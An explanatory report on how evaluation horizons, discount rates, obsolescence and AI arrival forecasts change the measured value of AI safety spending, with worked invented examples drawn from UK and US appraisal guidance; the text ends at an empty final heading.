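# Evaluation horizons for AI safety spending

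## What an evaluation horizon is

An evaluation horizon is the span of time over which someone counts the costs and benefits of a measure. For example, the builder of a flood wall pays for it in the first few years, while the floods may come at any time in the following decades. Most flood walls therefore look like a waste of money over five years but can look cheap over sixty.

AI safety spending follows the same pattern. It covers the money, staff time and computing power used to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, including, at the extreme, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. AI developers pay for some of this work, governments run institutes and grant schemes, and private funders support research outside the companies. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funding, estimates that the largest of these private funders, Coefficient Giving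 (formerly Open Philanthropy), made about $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 and expects the figure to reach $1 billion in 2026, though many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses from public information. The costs are immediate, but the main return is a lower probability of an event that may be years away or may never happen, so the measured value of the spending depends heavily on how far ahead an evaluation counts results.

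### Four spans of time

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant spending, defines the "time horizon" as the period over which an analyst assesses costs, benefits and risks. This horizon should cover the whole life of a proposal, from development to winding down. The standard length is 60 years for roads, railways and new buildings, and 10 years for regulations and most other proposals. For proposals with large effects beyond 60 years, such as research and development projects, the department agrees a period with the Treasury.

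British officials use "evaluation" only for the study of a programme after approval, and call the study beforehand "appraisal". In this report, an evaluation horizon applies to both. AI developers also use "evaluation" for a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, but the horizon is unrelated to how long such a test runs.

People confuse the evaluation horizon with three other spans. The measurement window runs from the start of a programme to the date someone reads its results. The budget horizon is the period for which a funder commits money or a decision-maker answers for results. The third span is the time until the danger arrives, which, unlike the others, nobody sets or knows.

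Suppose a foundation funds a method of detecting deception by AI systems. The grant lasts two years (the budget horizon), and the foundation reviews it after one year (the measurement window). The systems that make the method necessary appear in year eight (the time until the danger), and the foundation's analyst counts costs and benefits over ten years (the evaluation horizon). At the review, the foundation can examine papers, a prototype and some trials on current models. It can't observe any protection, because the method provides none until year eight, long after the grant ends, so all of the benefit falls in the last years of the analyst's ten-year period.

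A foundation that mistakes its measurement window for its evaluation horizon will conclude after a year that the grant achieved nothing. A longer evaluation horizon doesn't provide more evidence, because an analyst who counts effects over ten years still has only one year of observations and must forecast the other nine.

Real programmes show gaps of this kind. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, offers grants of one to two years. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. In the announcement, *Request for Proposals*, it noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. A funder can pay for a distant goal in short instalments, so a short budget horizon doesn't prove that the funder is short-sighted.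 But someone has to decide whether to renew the funding long before the goal is near.

### Discounting, hazard and the value of a statistical life

Once the horizon is fixed, the analyst still has to compare a cost this year with a benefit in year eight. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight given to a future benefit falls. The present value of a stream of future costs and benefits is what it is worth today after discounting. At a discount rate of r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t. The UK government applies a rate of 3.5 percent to most effects in the first thirty years. At that rate, £1,000 is worth £842 today if it arrives in year five and £759 if it arrives in year eight. Discounting therefore reduces the benefit of the deception detector by about a quarter, whereas a five-year horizon would have excluded it entirely.

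Hazard is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, shows how hazards turn into probabilities. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month, which is also the level at which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) that each leading company may impose. Over a year the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

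1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. The answer falls short of 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The gap is small over one year and large over ten: the hazards then add up to 1.2, which cannot be a probability at all, and the formula gives about 70 percent.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US Department of Transportation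 (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table of values it has since updated.

### Kinds of safety spending

Safety programmes differ in their lag, the time between spending and the first protection it gives. They also differ in their rate of obsolescence, which is how fast they lose protective value as AI systems change and older methods no longer suit them. The lags below are rough estimates based on how each kind of work is done, not on measurement.

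| Kind of spending | What the money buys | Lag | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Checks on a finished model for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Weeks to months | The next model, which needs tests of its own |
| Security | Barriers against theft and misuse of models | Months for access rules and software, years for specially built data centres | Attackers who find new ways in |
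| Alignment and interpretability research | Methods to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and to understand what happens inside them | Months to many years; some lines of work never pay off | New kinds of system that the methods do not fit |
| Training of researchers | People who can do the work | Years | The end of a career, or a change of field |
| Institutions for oversight | Laws, standards, and inspectors with the power to act on what they find | Years | Repeal, budget cuts or the loss of expert staff |

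The boundaries between horizons are not sharp. A test result becomes outdated when the model it describes does, but a good testing method may remain useful for several generations of models. A training program can also provide some protection early if the trainees do useful research while they learn.

Research is the hardest kind of spending to assign an evaluation horizon. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, so whatever a laboratory learns now lowers the hazard of every later model. In the paper's numerical scenario, a month of research at the laboratory's usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and twelve such months remove about 64 percent. Gan fitted these figures to the AI Futures Project's judgments. They are not estimates of what research achieves, and Gan concedes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Gan also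 works through a variant in which half the knowledge loses its value as models advance, and the two versions imply quite different useful lives for the same grant.

Funding and research may also happen years apart, separately from any delay before the research provides protection. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post based on a table of 323 events in 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, describes funding and research attention as rarely aligned, with one tending to follow the other by years. Some of the directions faded out. If the post is right about the timing, a lag measured from the grant date can miss useful work that, in some fields, came before the funding.

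### Why the value is hard to measure

A safety programme succeeds when a catastrophe does not happen, but a decade without one is weak evidence that the programme worked. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and a programme is equally likely to halve it or to have no effect. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 95 percent if the programme works and about 90 percent if it doesn't. After ten such years, an observer's confidence in the programme should therefore rise only from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Further years without a catastrophe would raise it slowly, and by then the funding decision is long past. Reviewers instead rely on what they can see within the measurement window, such as papers and test scores, and have to argue separately that these are related to the risk.

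The catastrophe also has no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. A transport department can estimate the value of a crash barrier by counting crashes on similar roads, but there is no such record for a loss of control over AI. Ordinary statistical ranges do not solve this problem, because, as the UK government warns its analysts, confidence intervals often fail to capture rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. Estimates therefore depend on judgment and differ widely. Gan takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project and compares it with 25 percent from the group Samotsvety Forecasting and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers.

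Part of that spread comes from the forecasts' different horizons. The 75 percent refers to the 18 months between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Samotsvety's figure covers the whole period up to 2100. A probability of catastrophe means little unless readers know which years it covers, and two forecasters can give different numbers without disagreeing about any single year.

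The last difficulty is how fast AI changes. Open Philanthropy predicted that the most capable AI system might change several times in 2025, a few weeks or months apart. At that pace, a one-year review examines work on models that others have already overtaken. Gan cites a finding that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which amounts to a sixteenfold increase over a two-year grant. A careful study of whether a method worked may come out after the systems it describes have gone out of use, and it may offer little evidence on whether the result carries over to their successors.

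### What the choice of horizon decides

The evaluation horizon can determine whether a programme is worth funding. Suppose a measure halves a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe for as long as it stays in place. Over one year, it lowers the probability of catastrophe from about 11 to about 6 percent, and over ten years from 70 to 45 percent. The benefit is four to five times as large over ten years, so a price that looks absurd on the one-year horizon may look like a bargain on the ten-year one.

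The choice of horizon can also reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose each costs £1 million. A testing project prevents £1 million of expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) in each of the next two years and nothing after that. A training scheme prevents nothing for four years and then £1 million a year for ten. Over a three-year horizon, the testing project prevents £2 million of expected harm and the training scheme prevents none. Over a fifteen-year horizon, the training scheme prevents £10 million before discounting, compared with £2 million for the testing project, and no plausible discount rate would close that gap. These figures are invented, but real projects with such different lags can also change rank when the horizon changes.

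The remaining question is when to do the research, since early work protects more of the years ahead, but later work can draw on stronger models and has less time to go out of date. Gan compares start dates for a one-year pause in which a laboratory moves its computing power from building stronger models to safety research, during the same 18-month period. If knowledge keeps its value and research stays equally productive throughout, an immediate pause is best and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive along the way but half of the early knowledge fades, the best start moves to the ninth month, though this only lowers the probability to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In this scenario, the durability of the knowledge matters far more than the start date, but a review after one year can hardly observe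 that durability.

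## How the cut-off date and the discount rate change the result

In an invented example, the US government spends $1 billion today on an AI safety programme that has no effect for three years. From year 4 on, the programme cuts each American's yearly risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. Across 340 million people, that means 34 fewer expected deaths a year. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the benefit is $340 million a year, setting aside whether a VSL suits catastrophes.

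The programme's net present value is the present value of its benefits minus that of its costs. The table shows it in millions of dollars for different cut-off dates (the last year the analyst counts). In the last column, the benefit starts at $340 million in year 4 and then falls by 30 percent a year.

| Last year counted | Lasting benefit, 3 percent | Lasting benefit, 7 percent | Fading benefit, 3 percent |
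|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Year 5 | −405 | −498 | −493 |
| Year 10 | +939 | +496 | −120 |
| Year 20 | +3,097 | +1,710 | −58 |
| No cut-off | +9,372 | +2,965 | −57 |

As long as the benefit lasts, the cut-off determines whether the programme looks worthwhile, and the discount rate has little effect. At both 3 and 7 percent, the programme loses money over five years and repays its cost over ten. The five-year result would be negative even without discounting, because that period includes only two years of benefit, worth $680 million. The ten-year result stays positive until the discount rate reaches almost 14 percent. The choice between 3 and 7 percent changes the sign only at a cut-off of seven years, when the programme is $157 million ahead at 3 percent and $60 million behind at 7 percent.

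As with the deception detector, discounting only shrinks a late benefit, while a cut-off removes it. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* gives a similar example of a policy that costs £100 a year for five years and returns £100 a year for fifteen years. The benefit-cost ratio is 2.29 at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, 2.02 at 3.5 percent and 1.85 at 5 percent, so the policy's benefits well exceed its costs at all three rates.

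The discount rate changes the size of the result, and the effect is larger when the cut-off date is later. With no cut-off, the programme is worth over three times as much at 3 percent as at 7 percent. That difference matters to a funder who can't afford every project with a positive value and has to rank them.

When the benefit fades, the conclusion reverses, and the discount rate matters more than the cut-off date. With obsolescence at 30 percent a year, the undiscounted benefits total $1,133 million, only a little more than the cost. The programme therefore repays its cost at discount rates up to about 2 percent, but at 3 percent it never does, whatever the cut-off date. Removing a year-10 cut-off entirely adds only $63 million in benefits.

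Fading and discounting both shrink later benefits by a fixed proportion each year. If the benefit fades by 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, each year's benefit has 68 percent of the present value of the year before. A benefit that didn't fade would lose value that quickly only at a 47 percent discount rate. The fade rate may therefore matter more than one or two points of the discount rate. If the benefit faded by 25 percent a year instead, the programme would end up $111 million ahead at the same 3 percent discount rate.

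### Where the discount rate comes from

The British government derives its discount rate from the Ramsey rule, a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey. The rule determines only how much one extra pound of consumption in year t is worth compared with one extra pound today.

One reason to discount a benefit in year t is that people will probably be richer by then, and an extra pound adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's. Economists usually write the wellbeing that an extra pound adds as c^(−μ), where c is the person's consumption and μ (mu) sets how fast the pound's value falls as consumption rises. If μ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gains half as much from the extra pound. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, it reaches c·e^(gt) by year t, and an extra pound then adds e^(−μgt) times as much wellbeing as it would today.

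The other part is impatience. A government may give less weight to wellbeing simply because it comes later, at a yearly rate δ (delta), which economists call pure time preference. That multiplies the value of the later pound by e^(−δt). Together the two effects give

e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) = e^(−(δ + μg)t),

so the weight of the extra pound falls each year at the rate

r = δ + μg.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), which supplements the Green Book, sets δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1 and g at 2 percent. The rule then gives a discount rate of 2.5 percent, most of it from growth. Thirty years of 2 percent growth would make people 81 percent richer, so an extra pound would add only 55 percent as much to their wellbeing as it does today. The remaining 0.5 percentage points come from impatience, and some economists and philosophers think this part should be zero when the benefits go to a later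 generation.

The Treasury then added 1 percent for "catastrophic risk" (L), which brought the rate to 3.5 percent. L allows for unpredictable events, such as natural disasters, that an appraisal would not otherwise include. It also contains a small premium because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with national income.

L complicates the appraisal of an AI safety programme because it may already include the risk that the programme is meant to lower. An analyst who estimates the risk from AI separately and also keeps L in the discount rate may count the same risk twice, and it isn't clear how much of it. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, notes that L combines existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified proportions. It recommends taking obsolescence out of the rate and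 showing it as a fall in the benefits themselves, as the fading column in the table does.

The Ramsey rule applies to money, but the main benefit of the invented programme is longer lives. HM Treasury set a separate rate of 1.5 percent for effects on health and life. It reasoned that an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as their incomes rise, so the growth term μg drops out. Under that guidance, the programme's ten-year value would be $1,145 million, compared with $875 million at the standard 3.5 percent.

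Freeman and Groom would drop the separate discount rate for health but get a similar result. They would put a money value on health in each year, let that value rise with incomes, and discount it like any other benefit. If the value rises by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3.5 percent, the net rate is about 1.5 percent. The invented example holds the VSL at $10 million, so if people pay more for safety as they grow richer, the table understates the benefits in later years.

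### Why rates decline with time

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next century, and that uncertainty lowers the discount rate for distant years. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent for ever. The present value of £1,000 due next year is then either £990 or £952. The average is £971, which corresponds to a rate of about 3 percent, halfway between the two possible rates.

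A benefit of £1,000 due in a hundred years is worth £370 today at a discount rate of 1 percent and £7.60 at 5 percent. The average is £189, which is the value a single rate of only 1.7 percent would give. Almost all of that average comes from the low-rate scenario. Under the Ramsey rule a low rate goes with slow growth, so distant benefits matter most if our descendants turn out not to be much richer than we are.

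The strength of the effect depends on how long spells of fast or slow growth last, because random good and bad years largely cancel out over a century. Freeman and Groom tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations are too small and too brief to lower the discount rate much. The rate falls markedly only if the economy may settle into a different growth regime. Many of the people they surveyed expect something like this, with growth drifting down from 1.5 to 1 percent over the next century. On this basis, they estimate that the discount rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years and very little after that.

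British guidance has used declining discount rates since 2003. Under the February 2026 schedule, the rate was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. Each rate applies only within its own band, so a benefit in year 60 is discounted at 3.5 percent a year for 30 years and 3 percent a year for the other 30. Its present value is 14.7 percent of its undiscounted value, compared with 12.7 percent at a constant 3.5 percent.

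A declining discount rate makes little difference to most AI safety spending. Research that protects people mainly over the next twenty years falls wholly within the first band, before the rate declines. The decline matters for work whose effects outlast a generation, such as securing a durable treaty or preventing a catastrophe that would also mean the loss of all later years.

Over such long periods, a small change in the discount rate also changes the result a lot. £1,000 due in ten years is worth £820 at 2 percent and £744 at 3 percent. If it is due in two hundred years, it is worth £19 at 2 percent and £2.70 at 3 percent. No one can estimate the right rate to within a percentage point, so Freeman and Groom recommend replacing discount rates with explicit welfare analysis for benefits more than 125 years away. The analyst would then model how well off people would be with and without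 the project.

### What fast growth from AI would do

The values of g in official guidance are based on the slow growth of rich economies, which AI might speed up. If AI raised consumption growth to 10 percent a year, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate of 13 percent, with δ at 0.5 percent and μ at 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend. The ten-year value of the invented programme (with a lasting benefit) would fall from $939 million to $42 million. At 16 percent growth the rate would be 20.5 percent, and the programme would never repay its cost even if its protection lasted for ever. On this reasoning, society today should sacrifice less for future people if AI will make them richer.

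For programmes that save lives, the conclusion depends on holding the VSL fixed while everyone becomes several times richer, which is hard to defend. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, the yearly benefit also grows by 10 percent, and most of the extra discounting disappears. The net rate is then roughly

δ + μg − g = 0.5 + 12.5 − 10 = 3 percent.

If willingness to pay grows only half as fast as income, the net rate is about 8 percent. Freeman and Groom ask for new research to measure how closely willingness to pay for health follows income. For AI safety, this relationship may matter more than any other term in the rule.

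Uncertainty about growth also lowers the discount rate. Suppose 10 percent growth and 1.5 percent growth are equally likely. The rule gives rates of 13 percent and about 2.4 percent respectively, which average 7.7 percent. But averaging the present values, as in the £1,000 example, gives an effective rate of 5.3 percent for a benefit in year 20. A funder who gives significant weight to an AI boom should use a higher rate than the official one, but one much lower than the boom alone would imply.

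Financial markets give little sign of such a boom. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded 1.7 percent over ten years and 2.2 percent over twenty. Investors confident of 10 percent growth would have little reason to lend at those rates, since they would expect to be far richer anyway. The yields are weak evidence, however, because investors may expect a boom but also fear a severe slump, and that fear makes people save more, which pushes yields down. Freeman and Groom suggest that the Treasury watch these yields and official growth forecasts, and review its discount rate early if either changes substantially.

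A deeper problem with applying the rule here is that its derivation takes the path of future consumption as given and values one more pound at some point along it. That works for a bridge but not for a programme meant to keep the economy from collapsing, because the programme's success helps to determine the path. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, a commentary from the British actuaries' professional body, raises the same doubt about judging fundamental change with tools designed for small decisions. Freeman and Groom again recommend explicit welfare analysis for the largest and most complex projects, which may alter the growth rate itself.

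### The American rates

The 3 and 7 percent rates in the table come from Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003 to guide US federal agencies in weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 3 percent rate is for effects on consumers. Spackman (2018) traces it to the assumption that society should discount as the average saver does, with the real return on long-term government debt as a rough measure. The 7 percent rate represents the pre-tax return on private capital and applies where a regulation displaces business investment.

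In November 2023 the OMB replaced its 2003 guidance, which used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, with a version that set the main rate at 2 percent. In January 2025 President Trump instructed the OMB, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Unless the OMB has issued another version since, agencies are back to 3 and 7 percent.

None of these discount rates would change whether the lasting version of the invented programme breaks even over ten years. The fading version comes out $1 million ahead at 2 percent, but loses $57 million at 3 percent and $250 million at 7 percent. A new administration could therefore turn a marginal safety programme into a failing one by raising the discount rate, without any new evidence about the programme or the danger.

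### The British rules and their 2026 revision

Under the February 2026 discount rates, the invented programme would have a net present value of $875 million if British officials counted ten years of benefits, as for a regulation, and $6.7 billion if they counted sixty, as for a railway, assuming the protection lasted that long. Switching from the ten-year category to the sixty-year one therefore adds about ninety times as much as lowering the discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, which adds only $63 million to the ten-year figure.

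An official can't simply pick the longer horizon for a short-lived programme. The UK government also requires analysts to correct for optimism bias, the well-documented tendency to expect projects to cost less, finish sooner and achieve more than they do. In safety research, a late finish reduces the estimated value especially sharply under a short horizon. If the invented programme needed six years instead of three before it protected anyone, its ten-year value at a 3 percent discount rate would drop from $939 million to $58 million.

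Analysts must also report switching values, the points at which changing one assumption would make a proposal poor value for money. They usually do this for costs or benefits, but the evaluation horizon has a switching value too. For the lasting benefit at a 3 percent discount rate, it is year 7, the first cut-off at which the programme's benefits cover its costs.

The discount rate changed in autumn 2026. The Treasury had commissioned Freeman and Groom in December 2025 because of concern that 3.5 percent undervalued the long-term benefits of large investments. The following table compares their recommendations with the February 2026 guidance.

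| Component | Guidance, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fall in the value of money as people get richer, μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth of consumption, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Allowance for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Sum of these | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| Risk term, L | 1% | 1%, or −0.5% for "social insurance" |
| Rate for years 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3%, or 1.5% for "social insurance" |
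| Rate for years 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5%, or 1% |
| Rate for years 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25%, or 0.75% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and the new one is closer to average growth over the last fifty years. The allowance for disasters is new, and it lowers the rate on a safe investment because people value secure savings more when they fear a severe slump. Freeman and Groom rounded the result up to 2 percent because bond yields, their survey and foreign guidance all pointed to about that level.

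L is still 1 percent, but it now accounts for systematic risk instead of the chance of catastrophe. Systematic risk is the tendency of a project's benefits to be large when the country is doing well and small when it is doing badly. A toll bridge, for example, earns most in a boom, when people need the money least, which justifies a somewhat higher discount rate for its benefits.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) records that in June 2026 the Treasury promised only to consider these recommendations. The formal response followed on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026), and the Treasury updated its discounting guidance the same day. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, the University of York (2026) reports, and did not accept the other three. They cut the headline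 rate to 3 percent and committed the government to reviewing it every five years. An official who wants to use the 1.5 percent rate would first need to find it in the updated guidance, because the review alone does not authorise it.

Freeman and Groom want officials to stop testing their results at several discount rates and to use a single rate for each level of risk and each span of years. For projects that affect later generations, officials would also publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year. For AI safety, the yearly figures seem more useful than the single rate, which would hide the fact that the fading version of the invented programme succeeds at 2 percent and fails at 3. A minister who saw that the programme delivers nothing until year 4 and $340 million in every later year could tell that a five-year appraisal would miss most of its value.

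### Whether AI safety spending counts as social insurance

Freeman and Groom use "social insurance" to mean public measures that protect the whole of society against severe risks and bring the largest benefits when the economy is in acute decline. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures that avert the largest attacks. The case for a lower discount rate follows from the μ in the Ramsey rule. With a μ of 1.25, an extra pound would be worth about 2.4 times as much to people if a disaster halved everyone's consumption. A project that delivers its benefits in such times is therefore worth more than its expected monetary benefit, and a lower discount rate roughly accounts for this.

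Much AI safety spending meets the first half of the definition, since it aims to prevent severe harm to society as a whole. The spending doesn't have to follow a disaster, because prevention also qualifies, as in the counter-terrorism example. Whether it meets the second half, the link with economic decline, is harder to determine and depends on which disaster the spending is meant to prevent.

The fit is close for an AI-assisted attack that shuts down power grids or releases an engineered virus, because the damage would come with a slump and the spending would serve much the same purpose as the reviewers' own examples. The fit is worse for harms that leave the economy intact. The most dangerous AI systems may well be the ones that drive a boom. If they caused thousands of deaths without stopping it, safety work would deliver its benefits while people were unusually rich, which would make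 it more like the toll bridge than the pandemic stockpile.

The argument for insurance doesn't apply to human extinction, because it assumes there are survivors who are poor and badly need help. Preventing extinction may still be worth a great deal, but a small adjustment to the discount rate can't capture that value. Freeman and Groom say that options methods, which put a value on keeping choices open, handle irreversible outcomes such as extinction better than standard discounting does.

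A department would probably have the best chance of persuading the Treasury to make an exception for narrow proposals, such as emergency plans for AI incidents or defences against AI-designed pathogens. An exception for a general alignment research fund would be harder to justify, because the fund's benefits spread over many scenarios, some of them prosperous. Either case would have to rest on scenarios because there is little data. Freeman and Groom found that good evidence is lacking on how the benefits of even ordinary British public projects move with the economy.

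If the benefit lasts, the invented programme shows a gain at either rate, and lowering the rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent would raise its ten-year value from $939 million to $1,145 million. If the benefit fades, the lower rate would turn a loss of $57 million into a gain of $32 million. Even then, the programme would not repay its cost until year 13, so an official with a ten-year horizon would still reject it.

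## When the danger comes and how long safety work stays useful

Much AI safety work matters mainly at one uncertain date, when AI first becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. The hypothetical $1 billion programme instead gave the same protection every year, as if the danger were always present. An analyst can derive an evaluation horizon for such safety work from how likely dangerous AI is to arrive in each year, how long the work takes to start protecting people, and how quickly it becomes obsolete.

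Suppose a project is ready after ℓ years and would then remove a share E of the risk, and that its effect halves every h years from then on. If dangerous AI arrives in year t, the project removes nothing when t is earlier than ℓ. Otherwise it removes

E × 2^(−(t − ℓ)/h)

of the risk. Multiplying this by p(t), the probability that the danger arrives in year t, and adding up all the years from ℓ onwards gives the expected cut in risk:

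Σ p(t) × E × 2^(−(t − ℓ)/h).

The horizon should run until the remaining terms are too small to affect the decision. This happens soon for work that goes out of date quickly. If an effect halves every two years, it loses 97 percent of its strength in ten, so a horizon that ends ten years after the work is ready captures almost all of the benefit. For work that lasts, the terms become small only once the danger has very probably arrived, so the horizon has to reach the last years in which the forecast gives the danger a meaningful chance of arriving.

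### Two projects and three dates

In an invented example, dangerous AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2028, a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2033 and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2045. The risk of catastrophe is the same at each date. Project A builds safeguards for current models. It removes 4 percent of the risk if the danger comes in 2028 and loses half its effect every two years. Project B costs the same and trains researchers, who are ready in 2033. It removes 3 percent of the risk if the danger comes then or later.

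By 2033, A's effect has fallen to 0.7 percent, and by 2045 to about 0.01 percent. Its expected cut is therefore 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 1.4 percent. B's is 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.1 percent. The table shows how these results change with the horizon, and if the probabilities are 60, 20 and 20 percent instead.

| Last year counted | A (30, 30, 40) | B (30, 30, 40) | A (60, 20, 20) | B (60, 20, 20) |
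|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.2% | 0 | 2.4% | 0 |
| 2035 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 2045 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

With the original probabilities, B is the better project, but an evaluation that stops at 2030 counts none of its value. Extending the horizon to 2035 isn't enough to correct this. B will have been running for two years by then, but most of its value comes from the possibility that the danger arrives in 2045.

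With the 60-20-20 probabilities, A is better at every horizon. The ranking changes when the probability of danger in 2028 reaches about 40 percent, if the two later dates keep their relative probabilities. A funder therefore only needs to know whether the 2028 probability is above or below about 40 percent, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

Errors in lag and obsolescence can matter as much as errors in the forecast. If B were ready a year late, it would miss the danger in 2033, and its expected cut would drop from 2.1 to 1.2 percent. A real forecast spreads the probability over many years, so a short delay would reduce the expected cut by less. If A's effect halved every six years instead of every two, the projects would be equally valuable. Discounting from 2026 at about 4 percent a year would also make them equal.

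### How far the forecasts disagree

Published forecasts of powerful AI differ by more than a decade. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, collects several. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

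Some of this spread is because forecasters are predicting different events. AI could automate most office work without being able to escape human control, or it could become dangerous before it has automated much. An analyst should use a forecast of the event that would create the danger.

The medians also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the single most likely year, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His 80 percent interval, which leaves out a 10 percent chance at each end, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's runs from three years to a hundred. The combined forecasts of thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 have 80 percent intervals that stretch from years to centuries.

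Forecasts also change quickly. The surveyed researchers' estimates of how long powerful AI will take became about 30 percent shorter in one year. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A funder who sets a horizon for a ten-year programme should expect to revise it before the programme ends.

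Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts differ enough to change which of the two hypothetical projects is better. Kokotajlo puts 28 percent of the probability in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next one and 37 percent after January 2033. If Project A has its full effect up to 2028 and that effect then halves every two years, it removes at least 1.3 percent of the risk on his forecast, while Project B removes at most 1.1 percent. Ord sees about a 20 percent chance within five years and a 50 percent chance by 2038. On his forecast, A removes at most 1.3 percent of the risk and B at least 1.5 percent.

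### What lag and obsolescence depend on

The value of a project with a long lag depends on the chance that it is finished before the danger arrives. In the Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write it, publish it and let readers act on it. A book on AI risk started now has about an 80 percent chance of being in time by Ord's forecast, and a chance below 50 percent by Kokotajlo's.

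Slow work can still be the better choice because its effects sometimes grow over time. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building an organisation and training students. When he first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. A three-year horizon would have excluded almost all of that result.

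More money doesn't always shorten a lag. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord compares deep research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish each storey before starting the next. If a safety problem has five stages that must be done in sequence, hiring five teams at once will not solve it five times as fast. Ord is less certain of this point than of his others, because his business examples suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

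How long safety work stays useful depends on how much future AI systems resemble present ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to remain relevant if powerful AI comes soon. Ord notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before his 2026 essay. Work tailored to today's companies, laws and political leaders can also go out of date. General skills, money and political influence stay useful longer, because people can redirect them once the problem becomes clearer.

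A fixed yearly rate of obsolescence is only an approximation, because methods go out of date as AI changes, and the speed of that change varies. In the variant of Gan's model in which half the safety knowledge fades, the loss follows the gain in capability, and half of that gain comes in the last three of the 18 months. The knowledge therefore loses 29 percent of its value over the first 15 months and 29 percent of the remainder over the last three. An analyst who measured the loss during the slow phase would greatly overestimate how long the work stays useful during the fast phase.

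One response is to keep some protection ready at all times. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that leading developers have an "anytime" approach, a set of safety measures they could put in place if very capable AI arrived before 2030. Such measures have almost no lag, but someone has to keep updating them, so an evaluation over several years should include that yearly cost.

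### Arguments for working now or later

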